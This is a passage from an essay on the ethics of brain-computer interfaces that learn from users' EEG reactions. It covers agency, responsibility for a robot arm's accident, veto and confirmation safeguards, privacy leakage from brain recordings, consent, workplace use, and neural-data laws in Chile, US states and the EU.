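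- In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, average agency scores were 1.59 when the hand followed the decoder, 0.78 with sham feedback and −0.35 when it did the opposite. The difference between real and sham feedback was not statistically significant.
- Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, found that poorer control over a robotic hand weakened the sense of agency, but the lack of bodily feedback did not appear to.

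The sense of having caused a movement depends on more than its outcome, at least for one implant user. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a man with tetraplegia whose implant moves his own hand by stimulating its muscles. The researchers could make either his hand or a virtual hand on a screen do what he had attempted or the opposite. Then they asked him, "Was it you who generated the movement?"

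He consistently answered yes when both hands matched his attempt and no when neither did. When only one matched, the timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex, about a quarter of a second before the movement, helped predict his answer. The decoder had detected an attempt in every trial, so the rhythm predicted his answer about the movement rather than whether he had tried to move, and it does not settle who had acted.

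Interviews with users fit the experiments. "I can make a machine do it," says Nicole, a user interviewed in *What is it like to use a BCI?* The interviewees tended to feel like the agent when the BCI produced what they had in mind, and when they saw it as a tool that could do nothing without them. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with people who have an implant that makes predictions and advises them. Such a device can come to feel like part of the person, or make people feel like strangers to themselves.

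Users' sense of responsibility may be just as selective. In a German survey by Jennifer Schmid and colleagues, respondents strongly supported holding users responsible for what they do with a BCI. But according to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, the same researchers found that users tend to deny responsibility, at least for actions that fail or cause harm.

A user with a good AI copilot will probably take credit for much of what the copilot does, and may disown a mistake that began with their own command. After an accident, a user's feeling about whether they caused it is therefore weak evidence of whether they did.

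### Reactions a person does not endorse

Suppose the woman also has a robot that greets visitors at the door and learns from her EEG. A man once robbed her, and she flinches whenever she sees someone who looks like him. The robot gets a reward of +1 for greeting a visitor and −2 whenever the decoder reports an error response. The decoder reports one after 30% of greetings in general, and most of these reports are false alarms. When the visitor is a man who resembles the robber, the rate is 70%. Greeting most visitors therefore earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on average, but greeting these men earns 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the robot learns to avoid them.

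The woman might be appalled. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Frankfurt thought that what matters most is which desire a person wants to act on, and that an addict who takes the drug while wanting not to act on the desire for it is in an important sense not acting freely.

The woman's flinch represents her even less than the addict's craving represents the addict. It may be fear, or just surprise, and she does not want it to determine whom her robot greets. Without the robot, she could flinch and then smile and shake the man's hand, but a robot that learns only from the EEG does not take the handshake into account.

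People's considered views aren't always better than their immediate reactions. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority. Someone can also endorse a prejudice, or talk herself out of a correct suspicion. Still, a reaction that a user rejects is poor support for a developer's claim that a robot has learned what she wants.

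Defenders of brain feedback can rightly reply that button presses and clicks are biased too. A person may press "dislike" because of a prejudice she has never noticed, and her mouse movements may reveal preferences she didn't mean to share.

But she can decide not to press a button if she notices that the flinch is unfair. She can't do that with the EEG response, which is over within about half a second, before she has had time to reconsider. She can take off the electrodes, but that also stops the robot from learning anything useful, or she can try to change the reaction itself, which may take years. So it would be unfair to blame her for the flinch as if she had pressed a button.

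The robot avoids the man at the door whether the woman flinched or pressed "dislike" on purpose, so he is no better off if she flinched. Her endorsement affects how much she is to blame, but a robot that shuns people because of how they look is objectionable either way, and its developer should prevent this behavior in both cases.

### Who is responsible for the spilled tea?

Suppose a visitor sits down beside the woman, and she pictures the arm handing him a cup of hot tea. She hasn't decided to do it. The decoder's evidence favours "hand over the cup" over "do nothing" by 3 to 2. On its own this gives a probability of 60%, and the arm moves only above 80%. But the copilot has learned that she usually offers visitors tea, so it starts with odds of 6 to 1 in favour. The combined odds are

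6/1 × 3/2 = 9 to 1

or 90%, and the arm moves. She tries to stop it, the decoder misses her attempt, and the tea scalds the visitor's hand.

The accident would not have happened if she had been thinking about something else, if the copilot had not used her habits, or if the developer had required confirmation before moving hot drinks. All three contributed, so causation alone can't divide up the responsibility, and the questions about control, foresight and intention are more useful for that.

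**The woman** deserves little or no blame. She did not start the movement on purpose, and she tried to stop it. She needs the arm to drink, and nobody can be expected to avoid picturing things at their own table. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that people who depend on BCIs may seem to deserve more blame than others because of factors beyond their control. Any host might picture handing over a cup, but her robot arm can act on that thought and scald someone.

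**The developer** bears most of the responsibility. The developer chose the 80% threshold, let the system reach it with the help of a guess based on habit, and could have measured how often imagined movements set off the arm.

**The copilot** made the decisive difference, but it can't apologise, pay compensation or answer in court. Rainey and colleagues mention a possible "responsibility gap", in which a device does something for which nobody seems fully responsible. There is no need to accept such a gap in this example, because people chose the copilot's rules and limits.

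If the woman had meant to scald the visitor, she would be responsible, as for any other assault. If she had switched off confirmation despite a clear warning, she would share the blame with the developer. A care partner who had disabled a safety limit would also share the blame.

Rainey and colleagues consider similar variations of Nina's wheelchair accident. She seems blameless if the BCI malfunctioned, or if she saw the bystander but could not correct the chair's course. If she was concentrating so hard on steering that she never noticed him, she may be responsible, and more training might help. If she didn't take enough account of the risk, she is responsible, though automatic evasion could protect other bystanders.

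Who should pay is a separate question from who is to blame. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review, reports that some ethicists would hold users responsible for unintended actions, as drivers are for their cars and owners for their dogs. Others would treat such actions as flaws in the device. In the case of the scalded visitor, the second approach seems better because the developer, unlike the woman, can fix the threshold.

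### Safeguards

The arm can be set to act unless the user vetoes the action, or to act only if the user confirms it. The difference is large when signals are unreliable, because a missed veto lets the arm make a mistake, while a missed confirmation only leaves it still.

In the earlier example, confirmation cut the arm's unwanted movements from 36 an hour to about one. If the woman instead tried to veto all 36 and the decoder detected 80% of her attempts, about seven would remain. A veto also has to come in time to stop the movement, and she would have a better chance of that if the arm showed what it was about to do and then waited a second.

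Confirmation also makes the movement more her own. On Steinert and colleagues' view, she lacks the control that an action requires if she can only veto the arm's movement, whereas a deliberate "yes" gives her executory control. Developers might use this to shift blame onto the user. A user who has to answer 36 false questions an hour may start saying yes without thinking.

Both safeguards take time. Rainey and colleagues suggest that a speech BCI could play a sentence privately before speaking it aloud, but this would probably make it slower than normal conversation. For a robot arm, extra steps could exhaust the user and rule out urgent movements. It makes sense to require confirmation before the arm moves hot tea, which could burn someone, but not before it moves a biscuit.

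| Safeguard | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop a movement that the user notices in time | A missed signal lets the movement go ahead |
| Confirmation | Stop most movements that the user never requested | Slow, and easy to approve out of habit |
| Log of what the system decoded | Help investigators find out what went wrong | Prevents nothing at the time |
| Review before learning | Keep rejected reactions out of the policy | The user has to understand the proposed change |

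A useful log would record the decoder's probabilities separately from the copilot's. After the spill, it would show that the decoder alone had reached only 60% and that the copilot's prior had raised the total to 90%. It could not show whether the woman had pictured the movement or attempted it, because the decoder had not distinguished the two.

None of this helps much with the robot at the door. The woman can't veto a flinch, and asking her to confirm every reaction would remove the advantage of learning without interrupting her. The robot could instead collect her reactions for a week. Before changing its policy, it could ask, "Should I stop greeting men who look like this?", which would give her time to think and a chance to say no.

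The question has to describe accurately what the robot has learned, which is difficult if the policy is a large neural network. She might also say yes to a lesson the robot should not learn. The developer should therefore rule out some lessons in advance, even if her brain signals reward them or she approves of them on reflection.

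## Who may collect brain-derived feedback, and for what?

A robot that collects the woman's reactions for a week has to store them. She agreed only to teach her own robot whom to greet, but its maker could later use the recordings to train another product or sell them to an insurer that wants to know about her health.

### What a recording gives away

EEG that people record to control a device can also identify them. In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) used public data from 54 people who imagined movements in two separate sessions. They trained programs to recognise each person from the first session and tested the programs on the second. The best program matched 89.2% of trials to the right person, compared with 1.85% by guessing. Keeping only the 8 to 30 Hz rhythms that a movement decoder needs does not protect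 people's identity, since the best result then rose slightly, to 90.8%.

They then tried to remove the identifying information. Each person has a typical pattern in how strongly the signals from different electrodes rise and fall together. The researchers shifted everyone's pattern towards the group average, then made the variation around it more alike from person to person. The best program's accuracy at identifying people fell to 9.9%. This is a big improvement, but it is still five times chance, and a program they didn't test might do better. Decoding of the imagined movements got worse by 2.1 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the decoder.

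All these programs identify a person by matching an anonymous recording to an earlier, labelled one of the same person, so they can't identify someone who has never worn a headset.

EEG can also reveal other personal details. In *Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) inferred people's gender and whether they had used a BCI before. Passive BCIs use signs of attention and mental workload to adapt to a person, and an employer could use the same signs to identify workers who are not paying attention.

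The evidence on health is harder to apply to BCIs. *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) warns that recordings of imagined movements might reveal depression or seizures, but does not demonstrate it. The most striking health predictions come from sleep clinics. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 585,000 hours of sleep recordings. From one night of recordings, it predicted 130 later conditions fairly well. For dementia, it correctly ranked which of two patients was at higher risk 85% of the time. However, it also used heart, muscle and breathing signals, along with the patient's age and sex, and age alone strongly predicts dementia risk. Nobody has shown that brain signals from twenty minutes of steering a cursor can predict disease as well.

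A company that deletes EEG recordings but keeps their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a large network computes from them, may still hold information about people's brain activity. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested three such networks and could estimate the strength of different brain rhythms from the embeddings, even for people whose data was not used to train the attack. Adding noise made it harder to link embeddings to known people but left much of the information about rhythms. Tai does not claim to have recovered the original EEG, diagnosed anyone or identified unknown people.

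### Asking the brain questions

A recording reveals more about a person if someone else chooses what they see. Martinovic, Davies and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2012 in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They put a gaming headset on 28 students and flashed pictures, numbers or words on a screen. About 300 milliseconds after people see something that matters to them, the EEG often shows a positive wave called the P300. The researchers ranked the items by how strongly each seemed to produce this wave.

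The first guess was right for almost 60% of students' birth months (chance was 8%) and about 20% of the first digits of their PINs (chance was 10%). If every digit were equally easy to guess and the errors were independent, a four-digit PIN would be right 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. That is 16 times the chance rate, but a thief would still usually fail. Logos didn't reveal which banks the students used, because the students recognised all of them. Photographs of cash machines worked better.

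The students were also partly cooperating, because they had memorised the PIN for the experiment and the researchers told them they would have to enter its first digit afterwards. Lange, Massart and colleagues later confirmed in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (2018) that an attacker can recover part of a PIN from EEG.

A person's EEG may reveal that they recognize a face even when they are looking for a different one. In *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces*, Hajilou and Bowman (2026) showed 14 students a stream of faces, each for 133 milliseconds, and told them to watch for one particular stranger. Some streams contained a lecturer the student knew well. The EEG distinguished familiar lecturers from unfamiliar ones in 8 of the 14 students by one analysis and 10 by another. Each analysis combined about 75 showings of familiar faces, and nobody was trying to hide what they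 knew, so police could not rely on this method yet.

In 2020 Laurens Krol, Pim Haselager and Thorsten Zander described a general version of this method, which they called cognitive probing. A computer presents an event, records the brain's response, updates its estimate of what the person thinks, and chooses the next event to learn more. The person doesn't have to respond deliberately or even know that they are being probed. In Zander's 2016 experiment, each cursor movement was a probe.

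A decoder that is too inaccurate for controlling a wheelchair may still be good enough for building a profile, because a profile can combine many readings. Suppose a news app is designed to infer whether the woman favours a political party, and its decoder reads her reaction to a story correctly only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of 25 readings will be right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. No one has demonstrated this for political opinions, and Gherman and Zander's decoder couldn't tell agreement from disagreement.

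An agent that learns from brain signals has to probe people to some extent. When the robot arm tries a new route over the laptop to see whether the woman objects, it does what the news app does. This is acceptable training rather than spying if she knows what the arm is trying to learn and there are limits on what it may try.

For now, a decoder must be calibrated to each person, which offers some protection, but an attacker can hide this step. Martinovic and colleagues, for example, mixed a photograph of Barack Obama with photographs of strangers and labelled the responses assuming that everyone would recognise him. Zander Labs, where Krol is research director, is working on decoders that need little preparation. According to NAT26 (2026), a conference programme, the first phase of the company's four-year project covered plug-and-play decoders and mobile hardware. Such decoders would help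 people who find calibration tiring, but would also make it easier to probe a stranger.

The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, from the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, proposes decoding signals on the device and sending out only the resulting commands. This works well for a cursor but much less well for feedback, because "she disliked this story" is itself the private information. The essay also proposes limiting commercial decoders to the brain's motor areas unless the user agrees to more, on the grounds that private thoughts lie elsewhere. But Kunz and colleagues found inner speech in the motor cortex, and even words that T16 had only heard. A visitor's words could therefore end up in her recordings without the visitor's consent.

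### Consent to an unknown decoder

The Stanford patients in the sleep study went to a clinic to have their sleep assessed. Thapa and colleagues trained their model on recordings from before 2020, when no doctor could have told a patient that a network would use the night's recording to estimate their risk of Parkinson's disease. BCI recordings may also be reused in ways that no one could have foreseen when they were made. Muhaimin and Nagarajan note that LaBraM, one of the networks Tai tested, was trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG from around twenty data sets.

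So a consent form can't list everything a recording contains, but it can limit how people use the recording. The woman can agree that a company may use her EEG to improve her arm's decoder, may not look for signs of disease, and must delete the recording after a year. She can understand those terms without knowing what a decoder in 2030 will be able to extract. The company should have to ask her again before using the recording for anything else.

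When a participant withdraws, a company can delete her recording, but a reward model trained on it will keep whatever it learned from it unless the company retrains the model without it. If researchers have published the recording, they can't recall the copies. Companies and researchers should state these limits plainly in the consent form, since many people will assume that "withdraw at any time" means their data will be gone.

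### Wearing a sensor at work

Some mining companies already have drivers wear SmartCap, a band that estimates fatigue from EEG. Paying people to wear headsets while they judge AI answers would be a short step from there, though so far the experiments have been small and have used volunteers.

An evaluator who needs the job may not feel free to refuse brain recording. European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give free consent to their employer, because refusing may have bad consequences for them. If a company offers an optional bonus for wearing the headset but later keeps only the people who accept it, wearing the headset has become a requirement. For evaluators to have a real choice, they would need to be able to do the same work with a keyboard, for the same basic pay, without managers seeing who had declined.

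The employer might also use the signal to check up on them. *Minding Rights*, a paper on neurotechnology and human rights, points out that these devices allow others to override a person's own account of their mental state. Suppose 5% of an evaluator's ratings are careless, and the decoder disagrees with 80% of the careless ratings and 20% of the honest ones. When it disagrees, the chance that the rating was careless is

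(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.17

so about five out of six accusations would be wrong.

People whose brain signals decode poorly may never be hired to give brain-derived feedback, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their judgement. EEG electrodes, for example, have to touch the scalp, and standard ones make poor contact through coarse, curly hair. Arnelle Etienne and colleagues designed electrodes for such hair in 2020, but a company with standard headsets might hire someone else.

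Excluding people can also change what the AI learns. Suppose a headset works for 800 of 1,000 people. Of those 800, 45% dislike a certain answer, as do 75% of the other 200. Then 51% of all 1,000 people dislike the answer, but a developer who had only the recordings would conclude that most approve. Developers could avoid this by letting the 200 give ordinary ratings and giving those ratings equal weight.

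### People who need the device

The risks look different to T15, who uses an implant to talk to his family and keep his job. According to the MIT essay, roughly 3.5 million Americans need help with communication because of severe motor or speech disorders, and most of them use tools that produce 10 to 15 words a minute. The essay argues that declining to use AI-enabled BCIs is not a neutral choice for people who are conscious but can't move. That seems right. Strict rules about reusing recordings also have a downside, because pooled recordings could shorten calibration for the next patient.

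But someone who depends on a device is in a weak position to refuse its terms. If a company makes data sharing a condition of using a speech implant, the user must accept or lose their voice. Background recalibration requires storing some data, so banning all recording is impractical. The company can separate the recordings it needs to keep the user's decoder working from those it wants for other purposes, and continue the service if the user refuses to share the second kind. The essay also suggests data trusts, in which an independent body holds the recordings on patients' behalf.

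### What the law covers

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, the company whose headset Martinovic and colleagues had used. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought an Emotiv headset and objected to the company keeping his recordings. Emotiv argued in part that it had anonymized the data for research. The court held that research use required separate, express consent and ordered the company to delete his data.

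In the United States, Colorado and California passed neural-data laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. They differ a good deal:

| Law or proposal | Inferences | Non-medical devices | Training AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution (2021) | Includes information that comes from brain activity | Yes | No specific rule, but the Emotiv ruling requires separate consent for research |
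| Colorado (2024) | Neural data only if someone uses it, or means to, for identification | Yes | No specific rule |
| California (2024) | Excludes inferences from non-neural data | Yes | No specific rule, but users can limit some uses |
| Montana (2025) | Excludes physical effects such as pupil size and breathing | Yes | Separate consent for use beyond the product's main purpose |
| Connecticut (2025, in force since July 2026) | Covers data from measuring the central nervous system, with no express rule on inferences | Yes | Consent for sensitive data, and disclosure of any training of large language models |
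| US MIND Act (proposed in 2025) | Would have the Federal Trade Commission study them | Would be part of the study | No direct rule |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes | Bans the emotion-inferring system, not training as such |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2025) | Yes | Yes | General guidance on consent and transparency |

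Other parts of the same laws may fill some gaps. A state that doesn't treat an inference about depression as neural data may still protect it as health data. But Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany, two ethicists, fear that laws focused on raw recordings leave companies free to combine them with other data and sell what they infer, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*

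The EU ban affects paid evaluators most directly. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction and surprise as emotions, so an employer who decodes whether staff are satisfied with a chatbot's answers would probably violate the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a decoder that detects only "error", because noticing a mistake isn't obviously an emotion. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover bands like SmartCap. In the US, California's consumer privacy law covers people acting as employees, but Colorado's and Connecticut's do not.

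UNESCO's Recommendation is the broadest of these texts but has the least legal force. The organisation's 194 member states adopted it in November 2025. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, it addresses use outside clinics. It also addresses private companies but is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*.

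### Do people need new rights?

In 2017 Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights in response to neurotechnology: cognitive liberty (the freedom to decide whether to use it), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Rafael Yuste and colleagues made a similar case the same year, and Yuste's campaign for "neurorights" helped bring about Chile's amendment. Christoph Bublitz replied in 2022 that the proposals were badly defined, and that lawyers should develop existing rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, before adding new ones. He also worried that a growing list of rights would weaken each one.

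Suppose a company sells a headset for relaxation. It keeps users' EEG and a record of what was on their screens, and uses both to train a reward model for a chatbot. The only notice users get is a line in the terms about "improving our services".

Supporters of new rights can point to how easily a company could do this under current state laws. In Colorado, the company could argue that the neural-data rule doesn't apply because it isn't using the EEG to identify anyone, even though the recordings could identify people. In California, users have to find out about the practice before they can object to it. A right to mental privacy would instead treat a person's reactions as their own unless they clearly agree to share them. The Emotiv case shows that such a right can help an individual win against a company.

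Bublitz's side has a good answer. Montana's requirement of separate consent would apply to the company without a new human right, and so would the European rule that companies must collect personal data for a specified purpose. Chile's court could have reached much the same result about consent through ordinary data protection law. "Mental privacy" also doesn't settle the hard questions in this case, such as whether the company must retrain the reward model when one user withdraws, or whether it may offer a discount for consent.

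A right that applies only to the brain would also not stop the company from dropping the EEG and training on mouse movements instead, as Chang and colleagues did. Users would be no more aware that they were training a chatbot, and the neural-data laws would no longer apply.

Bublitz has the stronger argument, provided that legislators write the detailed rules. Companies should need separate consent to train AI on people's involuntary reactions, whichever sensor records them, and should not be allowed to withdraw a service from those who refuse. Where there is no general privacy law, a constitutional right like Chile's is a reasonable start, because courts can apply it before the legislature passes detailed rules.
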